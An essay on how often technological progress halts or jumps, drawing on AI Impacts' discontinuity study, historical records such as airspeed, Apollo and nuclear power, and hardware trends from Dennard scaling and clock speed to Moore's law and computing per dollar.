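Ten halts in 2,000 years of growth give a rate of 0.5% a year, or a 2.5% chance of a halt within five years. If a list has no halts in Y years of growth, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the annual risk is about 3/Y, so 300 years without a halt are compatible with a risk of up to 1% a year. This formula assumes a constant risk, whereas under Lindy's law the risk falls as a trend ages.

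Nobody appears to have published a dataset of technological halts that meets these conditions. The closest is a large study of the opposite, sudden jumps in progress.

### AI Impacts' count of jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know whether AI might suddenly leap ahead, so it looked for leaps in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

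According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for data on the most promising ones, so these trends are not a random sample.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. In their example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

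Researchers found 88 jumps in technology that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused those 14. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

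Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can make a small advance look very large if that progress was slow. The Washington Monument counts as a large jump because it beat the height record in 1884, although it was only about 6% taller than the previous record holder. The researchers did not consider that jump robust.

About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to have them. The yearly rate also depends heavily on which years are counted. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, but pooling the years from all the trends gives only about 0.0002, even though this figure includes small and doubtful jumps. The pooled rate is lower because some series begin with thousands of years of very poor data.

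Park and Magee (2016) doubted that sudden jumps in performance happen at all, writing in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* that no known results showed a statistically reliable one. They argued that a fast-improving technology can seem to jump when data points are missing, and cited studies in which every technology examined improved exponentially over the long run. Missing data could explain some of AI Impacts' doubtful cases, but not the atomic bomb. A technology can also stall for decades and still improve exponentially over the long run.

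### Jumps and halts

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses AI Impacts' count to support Google DeepMind's plan for developing AI safely. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not jump far ahead while compute, data and research effort increase gradually. If this holds, DeepMind can test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next.

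Shah and colleagues also give two reasons to expect few jumps. One is that luck averages out when progress has many independent sources. The other is that if a technology needs solutions to several problems, a breakthrough on one achieves little until researchers solve the rest. They treat AI Impacts' study as a check on this reasoning and conclude that the base rate of large jumps is fairly low.

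That conclusion closely matches AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which called the default chance of a jump "quite low". At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and had not finished looking. Grace (2020) reported the fuller count in *Discontinuous progress in history*, by which time she had come to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

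AI Impacts also measured jumps relative to time, while DeepMind's assumption is about jumps relative to inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far more than anyone had spent on explosives before, so the atomic bomb was a smaller jump relative to spending than relative to time. This difference probably favors DeepMind's assumption, because some of the jumps AI Impacts counted came with sudden increases in effort.

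We can't tell from any of this how often technologies stop improving. The second reason could even work the other way, because one hard problem can delay everything else.

AI Impacts' method also misses halts. If a trend makes no progress for a century and then catches up all at once, the method records neither a jump nor the halt. Grace mentions one of the longest halts in the data, which was in building height. Egyptian builders raised the record from 13 metres to 146.5 metres with five successive pyramids, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

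She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their growth rate. In 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with an upward jump. Many of the changes were therefore probably accelerations, but she did not count slowdowns separately.

### A rough rate from four records

Four of AI Impacts' trends follow records whose dates are easy to check, so we can roughly estimate how often progress halted. The table extends these trends to 2026. A halt is any period of at least 25 years in which nobody beat the record, and the years of growth exclude halts.

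| Record | Start | Latest record | Halts | Years of growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet and propeller aircraft | 1903, 30 mph | 1976, 2,193 mph | Since 1976 | 73 | 6.2 |
| Crossing the Atlantic | 1841, 11 knots | 1974, 1,569 knots | Since 1974 | 133 | 7.2 |
| Land speed | 1898, 39 mph | 1997, 763 mph | Since 1997 | 99 | 4.3 |
| Longest bridge span | 1826, 176 m | 2022, 2,023 m | 1890–1917 and 1937–1964 | 146 | 3.5 |

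Five halts in 451 years of growth give a rate of about 1.1% a year, or a 5% chance of a halt within five years. With so few halts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6% a year. Five is a generous count, because the same type of aircraft, the Lockheed SR-71, set both the airspeed and Atlantic records. The count also depends on how long a record must stand to qualify as a halt. The bridge record stood for 24 years before 2022, so a 20-year rule would have added a sixth halt, while a 30-year rule would have left only the two that followed the SR-71's records. The table leaves out the height of buildings and towers, where the dates depend on whether antennas count, but that record also went unbroken for long periods, such as the 41 years after the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.

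The choice of trends probably makes halts look too common. Records for size and speed become very expensive to beat, and often nobody needs a new one. AI Impacts also studied how much information people could send and how far, and found fairly smooth growth from 1840 to 2015. Adding those 175 years lowers the rate of halts to about 0.8% a year.

A bigger problem is that the risk of a halt may depend on the number of doublings rather than years. The four records doubled about 21 times and halted five times, or once every 4.2 doublings. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, which would mean 15 doublings in five years. The chance of a halt in that time is 5% if the risk depends on years, but 97% if it depends on doublings.

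Neither 5% nor 97% is a sensible forecast for AI. Telecommunications capacity doubled far more often than the four records combined, so including it would greatly reduce the estimated risk of a halt per doubling. But the gap between the two figures shows why "technologies rarely halt" is hard to apply to a field that moves much faster than those in the historical record. The chance of a halt caused by a war or an election should depend on how many years pass, while the chance of one caused by running out of money, materials or easy ideas should depend more on how far the technology has grown.

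### The airspeed record

On 28 July 1976, an SR-71 reached 2,193 mph, or about 3,530 km/h. No piloted jet has officially flown faster since.

Until 1955, the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, beat it by 310 mph, and AI Impacts puts the growth rate after that at 129 mph a year. The record doubled between 1955 and 1962. If it had kept doubling every seven years, it would have passed 6,000 mph by the mid-1970s.

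The fast growth had ended by 1965, when Lockheed's YF-12A reached 2,070 mph. Eleven years later, the SR-71 flew only 123 mph faster, which is growth of about 0.5% a year. This was a halt and not just a slowdown, because growth fell almost to zero within a couple of doubling times.

Heat was part of the cause. At three times the speed of sound, the air heats an aircraft's skin more than ordinary aluminium can withstand, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium. Jet engines are also harder to design for these speeds. But faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, an experimental rocket-powered aircraft, had reached 4,520 mph in 1967.

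Demand for faster jets had also weakened. Early intercontinental missiles flew at about 11,000 mph, so armed forces no longer needed faster bombers to deliver nuclear weapons. Satellites took over much of the reconnaissance. Concorde carried airline passengers at supersonic speeds from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel and few people could afford the fares. Most passengers today fly no faster than in the 1960s, although their tickets are much cheaper.

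### Crewed flights to the Moon

In 1961, Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space and reached an altitude of 327 km. In 1970, the crew of Apollo 13 travelled about 400,000 km from Earth. That is a 1,200-fold increase in nine years, or a doubling every ten or eleven months, although most of it came in a single step when Apollo 8 flew to the Moon in 1968.

American astronauts landed on the Moon six times between July 1969 and December 1972. After that, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for more than 53 years, until NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

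The halt was a political decision. The United States had set out to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and once it had won, few politicians wanted to keep paying. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and fell to about 1% by the mid-1970s. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970. The technology still worked, but the factories and teams that produced it broke up, so restarting later meant designing new rockets and spacecraft.

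In August 1968, four months before Apollo 8 flew and almost a year before the first landing, NASA decided to stop producing the Saturn V, the only rocket that could take people to the Moon. This cut to a necessary input was a warning that a chart of how far people had travelled from Earth would not have given.

Robotic probes took over much of the scientific work and have now visited every planet in the solar system, but they didn't help people who wanted humans to live on other worlds. Whether something else served the wider purpose therefore depends on whether that purpose was research or settlement.

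### Nuclear power stations

American power companies ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973. They stopped ordering them after 1978 and didn't start again for about 30 years. They also cancelled many of their earlier orders.

Reactor orders had already stopped by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, although people often blame the accident. Slower growth in demand for electricity was a more important cause. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, doubling every decade, and power companies ordered reactors to meet the demand they expected. After the oil crisis of 1973, the growth rate fell by more than half. Meanwhile, construction took longer than planned, safety rules changed while reactors were being built, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive. The accident then increased public opposition and made a recovery in orders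 less likely.

How abrupt the stop looks depends on the measure. Reactor orders collapsed within five years, but companies were still finishing older projects, so the number of working reactors kept rising until about 1990. Electricity output rose for even longer, because operators learned to keep reactors running for more of the year. American reactors produced about 40% more electricity in 2010 than in 1990, even though there were fewer of them.

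Other Western countries stopped for different reasons. France built most of its reactors after American orders had collapsed, and slowed down once they supplied about three quarters of its electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. China has built reactors quickly in recent decades, so the halt was regional and the technology had not reached a limit.

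Western countries still got their electricity, first mostly from coal and gas and later also from wind and solar. But coal and gas did not match nuclear power's very low carbon dioxide emissions.

### Nails and antibiotics

Some trends end much less dramatically. In *The Price of Nails since 1695* (2022), the economist Daniel Sichel studied a product that has changed little in three centuries. Relative to other consumer prices, the price of nails in the United States fell by a factor of about ten between the late 1700s and the mid-1900s, halving roughly every 45 years. Blacksmiths once made nails one at a time, but manufacturers developed machines that cut them from metal plates, and later machines that made them from steel wire.

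The price then stopped falling and began to rise. Sichel attributes this partly to more expensive materials and partly to competition from imports, which pushed American manufacturers towards specialised nails. Machines were also already making nails with very little labour, so there was less left to save. A forecaster in 1950 who extrapolated from about 150 years of falling prices would have been wrong about the next 70 years.

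Nails cost more than they used to, but nail guns let builders drive them much faster, so the cost of an installed nail, including labor, rose less than the price of the nail.

Antibiotics are a clearer case of an exhausted input. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, researchers discovered most of the antibiotic classes that doctors still use, many of them by testing bacteria and fungi from soil. The common compounds were the easiest to find, so as the search went on, researchers kept finding the same ones. Very few new classes have reached patients since the 1980s.

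Weak demand made things worse, because doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so its developer sells very little. Chemists have kept many of the old classes useful by modifying them, but resistance is spreading, so these modifications may not keep working.

### Which causes acted abruptly

These abrupt stops came mainly from political decisions and lack of demand. The Apollo programme depended on one government, which could end it by cutting its funding over a few budgets. Many companies ordered reactors in the United States, but all relied on the same forecast of electricity use and stopped ordering when it proved wrong.

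Funding can also disappear after a single failure. According to Grace, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for only about a month in 1858, and the next working cable came eight years later. Engineers had already shown that a cable could work, but the public had lost confidence, and lack of support caused most of the delay.

A trend can also depend on demand without anyone noticing. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in 1918, fired shells to a height of about 26 miles, roughly two and a half times the previous record. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the altitude record had been a poor measure of what engineers could do, and a plateau in it would have been weak evidence that they had reached a limit.

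Political causes can also act slowly. Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University argues in *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, a Chicago Booth interview about his book *How Progress Ends*, that progress stalls when established companies and institutions block new ideas. He says an aircraft engineer in the Soviet Union could ask the Red Army for money and then perhaps two or three other bodies, and if they all refused, the idea went no further. In the United States, one investment firm turned down Google, but others could still back it. By this reasoning, a field with many independent sources of money should be harder to stop. Frey's account does not explain every slowdown, and he admits that he may not have fully answered why research productivity has fallen since the 1990s.

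Physical limits usually slow progress more gradually, because each improvement costs more as engineers approach the limit. The rise in airspeed ended quickly only because few customers would pay the extra cost of flying faster. But a physical limit can sometimes stop progress abruptly, as when heat ended the rise in processor clock speeds within a few years in the mid-2000s.

People can also be wrong about where a limit lies. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance, and physicists once thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or −243°C. In 1986 and 1987, researchers found a new family of superconductors, one of which worked above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and AI Impacts estimates that it then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

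In these examples, progress slowed most gradually when inputs were exhausted. Antibiotic discovery declined over a couple of decades, and nail prices changed even more slowly. Researchers can usually see this kind of slowdown coming, because each new result takes more and more effort.

We can't tell from these cases how common each cause is, since people remember them because progress stopped. They do suggest that falling budgets or orders can be an early warning. Budgets fell years before the Moon landings ended, and orders fell years before the number of American reactors levelled off.

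### Whether science is running out of new ideas

An exhausted input usually affects one field, but many technologies could slow at the same time if science as a whole were running out of important ideas. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents and reported a decline in disruptiveness that seemed to fit this worry.

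Their measure, the CD index, is based on citations. If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers should cite the discovery and ignore the work it built on. If it only adds to earlier work, they should cite both. For each paper, the index is

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If ten later papers cite only the new paper, five cite both and five cite only its references, the score is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25.

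Park, Leahey and Funk scored how disruptive papers and patents were, using citations from the first five years after publication. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they studied, and the average for patents fell similarly between 1980 and 2010. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same each year. The average fell because researchers published far more of everything else. This resembles Chollet's claim that growing effort produces a constant amount of important work.

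In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that most of the decline came from faulty data. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such records are more common among older papers, often because the database failed to capture their references. These false scores raised the early averages, and the average fell as the records improved. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers and patents without references, most of the decline disappeared.

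Park, Leahey and Funk replied that they still found a meaningful decline after excluding these records. Other critics point out that papers now have longer reference lists, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a discovery and the work it built on. That lowers the score even if discoveries are just as important as before. The size of the decline is in serious doubt, and correcting for all these problems may leave little of it.

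Even a large decline in this score would not show that technology was about to stop improving. The average score for patents in computers and communications fell by almost 80% between 1980 and 2010, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than 10,000-fold.

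## Plateaus in computer hardware

People cite computer hardware as evidence both that long trends last and that they break. Under Moore's law, chips have gained transistors at a fairly steady rate for more than half a century. The evidence for a break is clock speed, which grew 760-fold in 25 years but has not doubled since 2004. Both trends describe the same chips, and for decades shrinking transistors drove both. Whether computing has plateaued therefore depends on the measure.

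### Dennard scaling and clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues explained in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974) why smaller transistors allow faster clocks. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

P = C · V² · f

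where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage in proportion. C falls to 0.7 of its old value, V² falls to about half, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Multiplying these gives half the old power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip gives off as much heat per square millimetre as before. This is Dennard scaling, and it gave engineers more transistors and faster ones in each generation without extra cooling.

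Dennard scaling works only if the voltage falls as transistors shrink. If the voltage stays fixed, each smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

The supply voltage stopped falling much because transistors leak current. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. A lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold, but a little current flows even when the switch is off, and it grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Figures from Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), imply that lowering the threshold by 160 millivolts raises this leakage about 100-fold. This relationship depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking transistors doesn't help. The supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the mid-1990s to about 1.3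 volts in the chips of the early 2000s, and then hardly changed. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate, which became a serious problem once that layer was less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). From 2007, a new hafnium-based insulator reduced this second leak, but the voltage problem remained.

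Clock speed had also been growing faster than Dennard scaling alone allowed. Horowitz and colleagues found that it doubled with each generation instead of rising by 40%, because designers also divided the work into shorter steps. This helped raise heat per square millimetre 30-fold in about two decades. The trend would have looked unusually strong to a forecaster in 2000, partly because designers were bringing chips closer to the limit on how much heat they could give off.

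Intel changed course quickly. In May 2004, it cancelled its next Pentium 4 and a related server chip and brought forward chips with two processors, or cores, as Burt (2004) reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*. Dual-core Pentiums went on sale in April 2005, less than a year later. IBM's Bernard Meyerson said that "classical scaling is dead", in a press report summarised by The Kurzweil Library as *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*. In October 2004, Intel also dropped its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. The Register (2004) still expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006, but the company's first desktop processor with a standard speed of 4 GHz came out in 2014.

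Intel's clock speeds rose from 5 megahertz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That is 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. The rate is almost the same if measured from 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. If that growth had continued for another 22 years after 2004, desktop processors would now run at about 1,300 GHz. The fastest ones reach about 6 GHz in short bursts, less than 1/200 of that speed. The trend would probably have failed for another reason anyway, because at 1,300 GHz light travels less than a quarter of a millimetre per clock cycle, so a signal couldn't cross the chip in time.

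Growth in clock speed halted, falling from 30% a year to about 2% within a single doubling time. Specialists could partly foresee this. The 1974 paper warned that leakage would not scale. A comment on GreaterWrong, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, argues that engineers knew the limits long before they mattered, but were much less sure whether someone would find a way around them. As late as 2002, the industry's official roadmap projected that clock speeds would rise to about 29 GHz in 2016. Kurzweil used its figures to extend *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, which came out the year after Intel's cancellations.

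### Single-processor performance

Users care about how fast their programs run, which depends on more than clock speed. The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson tracked performance on a standard set of programs and divided the record into periods.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
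| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years |
| 2015–2018 | about 3% | about 20 years |

Other estimates show the same slowdown. Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, drew a line through the results by eye and found a 28-fold gain from 1996 to 2004, then a 4.6-fold gain over the next eight years. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also puts the end of 50% growth at around 2004.

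This decline was gentler than the one in clock speed. Over about 12 years, annual growth roughly halved, halved again, and then fell to a few per cent. Even so, processors became only about nine times faster by 2018, whereas fifteen more years of 52% annual growth would have made them over 500 times faster.

The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 test results from 2017 to 2024 and finds that they kept improving, so Hennessy and Patterson's label for the last period, "End of the Line", was too gloomy. The fitted trend is linear, though, so its percentage growth falls over time.

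### What parallel and specialised chips added

In a 2019 talk, *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, Hennessy broke down four decades of progress by source. Clock speed rose about 1,300-fold, from 3 MHz to 4 GHz. Handling longer numbers at once gave a factor of about 4, executing several instructions at the same time gave 10 to 20, and putting 32 cores on a chip gave up to another 32. Multiplied together, these factors give a total improvement of roughly two to three million times. Clock speed accounted for about half of the doublings in that total, and it had stopped rising.

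The cores help only if a program can share its work among them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, n processors speed the program up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With 64 processors, a program that is 1% sequential runs 39 times faster, one that is 10% sequential runs about 9 times faster, and one that is half sequential runs almost twice as fast. Unlimited processors would raise these figures only to 100, 10 and 2.

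Neural networks do well under this formula because most of their work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which divides easily among thousands of small processors. In 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described how the company had made a single chip about 1,000 times faster at running neural networks in roughly ten years. Using shorter numbers contributed a factor of 16, instructions that do more work at once a factor of 12.5, and skipping multiplications by zero a factor of 2. Better manufacturing processes, which people usually associate with Moore's law, contributed a factor of only 2.5.

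Some sources of these large gains will run out. Dally's factor of 16 came from cutting numbers from 32 bits to 8. Nvidia's latest chips can use 4-bit numbers, and a number needs at least 1 bit.

### The several versions of Moore's law

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on the type of chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. He predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years and switched to counting components on the most complex chips. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) reports that Moore attributed the well-known figure of 18 months to an Intel colleague, who had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. Later writers applied the 18 months to processing power and then to the price of computing.

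Tuomi argues that Moore's law was never one law, and that the usual versions don't fit the data. On Intel's processors, the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the first Pentium families. The count then jumped when Intel moved memory onto the processor chip, because memory packs more transistors into the same space. Because there were many types of chip and many possible dates for each, people could choose points that made a straight line.

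He is right that the trend was much less regular than its reputation suggests, and Moore's law was a poor guide to any particular five years. But his own end points fit the second version of the law surprisingly well over the full 29 years. Intel's first processor had about 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is a doubling every 2.0 years.

The price version fits the evidence less well, at least before the 1990s. Tuomi cites studies in which computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 20% to 30% a year, and converts this to a halving every 45 or 32 months. That conversion treats the falls as if they were rises. The correct figures are about 37 and 23 months, both still longer than 18 months. One series he cites shows desktop prices falling by 41% a year between 1994 and 1999, which would be faster than a halving every 18 months, but another study found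 a fall of about 17% a year for almost the same period.

Tuomi also thought the law was becoming a misleading guide to the future, because the chip industry had grown under unusual conditions in which it could sell nearly everything it learned to make. Transistor counts have nevertheless kept close to the two-year rule since he wrote. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, split equally between two joined pieces of silicon. The 104 billion on each piece amount to a doubling every 2.1 years since the Pentium 4. Part of this growth came from making chips larger, as each piece has almost four times the Pentium 4's area. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every two and a half years.

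Chip density now improves more slowly and less evenly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says its 2-nanometre process, in mass production since late 2025, fits about 15% more onto a chip than the previous process. The memory cells on its chips hardly shrank between its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations.

The cost per transistor may have stopped falling much earlier. In 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented an analysis in which it had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Manufacturers keep their prices secret, so such estimates are uncertain, and Intel has claimed its own costs kept falling after that. If Shah is right, Moore's original law, which was about the cheapest way to make a component, ended more than a decade ago, while the version about transistor counts continued.

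### Repeated forecasts of the end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades. Pountain (2005), in *Less is Moore*, calls such predictions a rite of passage for technology journalists and admits to his own attempt in 1997. Fixmer (2002), in *Internet Insight*, already wrote of "perennial predictions" that the law would run into physical limits. A month later, Finney (2002), in *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, relayed a trade-press prediction that the existing chip technology would reach its limits in about a decade, with no successor in sight.

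The last of these forecasts was partly right. Flat transistors did run out of room at about the expected time, and from 2011 Intel replaced them with transistors that stand up from the surface like fins, a change of shape that nobody could foresee in 2002. Shah's date for the end of falling costs is also ten years after the forecast.

At Moore's revised rate, a tenfold error about the ultimate limits of chips would shift the end of Moore's law by more than six years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Tuomi claims the shift would be only a few months.

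### The researchers behind each doubling

Moore's law is the usual example of a trend that seems to continue by itself. According to Mollick (2006), academics and the press treat it as the premier example of a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies use it to set production goals. He finds this reputation hard to reconcile with the law's actual record. Economists have also estimated how many people it takes to meet such goals.

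Bloom and colleagues used chips as a leading case in their study of research productivity, which they defined as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

They assumed a constant growth rate of 35% a year, equivalent to a doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up research spending at some 40 chip companies and equipment makers and divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate was constant, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

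Every measure shows a rise, but its size depends on whose spending is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure gives an 8-fold increase, while counting only Intel and AMD gives 352-fold, presumably because both companies were tiny in 1971.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how chips would have improved if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. If research gets harder as chips become denser, and not simply as time passes, growth in transistor counts would have slowed gradually from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014, with no abrupt stop. Chips in 2014 would have had a little over 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of more than three million times as many.

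Productivity also fell only if output is measured as percentage growth. Measured in transistors added, each researcher's yearly output rose almost 200,000-fold. But people who extrapolate Moore's law extrapolate the percentage growth, and sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers.

Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that the industry couldn't keep increasing its effort like this, and that the strain must explain much of the recent slowdown in computing power. About two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel try to today. The transistor trend continued, but it came to depend on a few firms with very large budgets.

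### Hard disks and supercomputers

The storage density of hard disks followed a trend as long and as steep as that of transistors. IBM's first disk drive stored about 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956, and drives stored about 600 billion by 2010, so density doubled every 1.9 years for 54 years. In 2009, Mark Kryder and Chang Soo Kim calculated that if density kept growing by 40% a year, a drive of the size used in laptops would hold more than 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. The largest drives of that size in 2020 held 5 terabytes.

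Disk density only about tripled between 2010 and 2024, or roughly 8% a year. Growth slowed sharply within a few doubling times, though not to zero. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can flip them. Materials that resist this are also harder to write on. Seagate's solution, heating each spot with a laser while writing, took about two decades to develop and reached large-scale production only in 2024. Flash memory took over in laptops and phones, where speed and size matter most, but it still costs more per byte, so it didn't give people who wanted cheap bulk storage what they would have had if the disk trend had continued.

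The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, shows a later and milder slowdown. The table gives the combined speed of all 500 machines.

| List | Combined speed (operations per second) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.1 trillion | |
| June 2013 | 224,000 trillion | 1.1 years |
| June 2025 | 13.8 million trillion | 2.0 years |

Had the old rate continued, the 2025 total would have been about 24 times higher. Supercomputers already used many processors, so for several years after 2004 their builders could make up for stalled clock speeds by adding more. But each addition now needed more electricity and a larger budget.

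The list also misses many of the biggest machines, because owners choose whether to submit results and most AI companies don't. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. They attributed the growth about equally to faster chips and to the use of more chips. So the slowdown on the TOP500 is real for the publicly funded scientific computers that dominate it, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown in all large computers.

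### Computing per dollar

The longest records in computing measure how much calculation a dollar buys. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times better than calculation by hand, depending on the standard. He found a sharp break around the Second World War, with slow progress before it and very fast progress afterwards.

In *What Next?*, Jim Gray (1999), a database researcher at Microsoft, wrote that computer performance per dollar had doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year since 1985. He attributed the yearly doubling to hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40%. He thought this pace would continue for several more years.

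The doubling time has since lengthened. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar, at a fixed numerical precision, improves by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Over 20 years, Gray's rate would give a million-fold gain and Epoch AI's about 190-fold. The two series measure different things, and using lower-precision numbers adds some further gain to the second, but hardly enough to close a gap of more than 5,000-fold. Computing per dollar never stopped improving, but it slowed to about the pace of Gray's middle period.

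Current AI chips can look faster than this because the meaning of "chip" has changed. The table compares the two chips Suleyman's figures are based on, Nvidia's A100 (2020) and Blackwell B200 (2024), on the same 16-bit arithmetic.

| Trillion operations per second | A100 | B200 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 312 | 2,250 | 7.2-fold | 1.4 years |
| Per piece of silicon | 312 | 1,125 | 3.6-fold | 2.2 years |
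| Per watt | 0.78 | 2.25 | 2.9-fold | 2.6 years |

The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest that manufacturers can print, and draws about 1,000 watts instead of 400. If Dennard scaling had continued, chips of the same size would have become faster without needing more power.

Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 version, is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic and no faster in 16-bit. Nvidia says its 2026 chip, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell, and runs AI models up to five times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. Most of that claimed gain must therefore come from design. This pace of improvement is impressive, but it depends heavily on 4-bit arithmetic.

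### Programs that can't run in parallel

When engineers could no longer make a single processor much faster, they used many, and the total amount of computation kept growing. People often point this out when clock speed is cited as a trend that stalled. Computation per dollar did keep growing, but not at the same rate.

Adding processors does little to speed up work that has to happen in order. To simulate how a protein folds, a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and starts again. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one thousandth of a second takes some 500 billion steps. If each step takes a millisecond of computing time, the whole run takes 16 years. More processors make it possible to simulate a larger protein, but they soon stop making each step faster, because they spend their time exchanging results. Anton,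 a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built for this one task, cut the computing time per step to about a hundredth of a millisecond. Few other sequential problems have had a sponsor willing to pay for a specialized supercomputer.

Before 2004, a slow program would run about twice as fast on a new computer two years later, without any changes to its code. Afterwards, programmers had to rewrite it to use several cores to get that speedup, if they could. Gray had warned in 1999 that computer scientists hadn't made parallel programming easy, and that people adopted systems requiring it only as a last resort.

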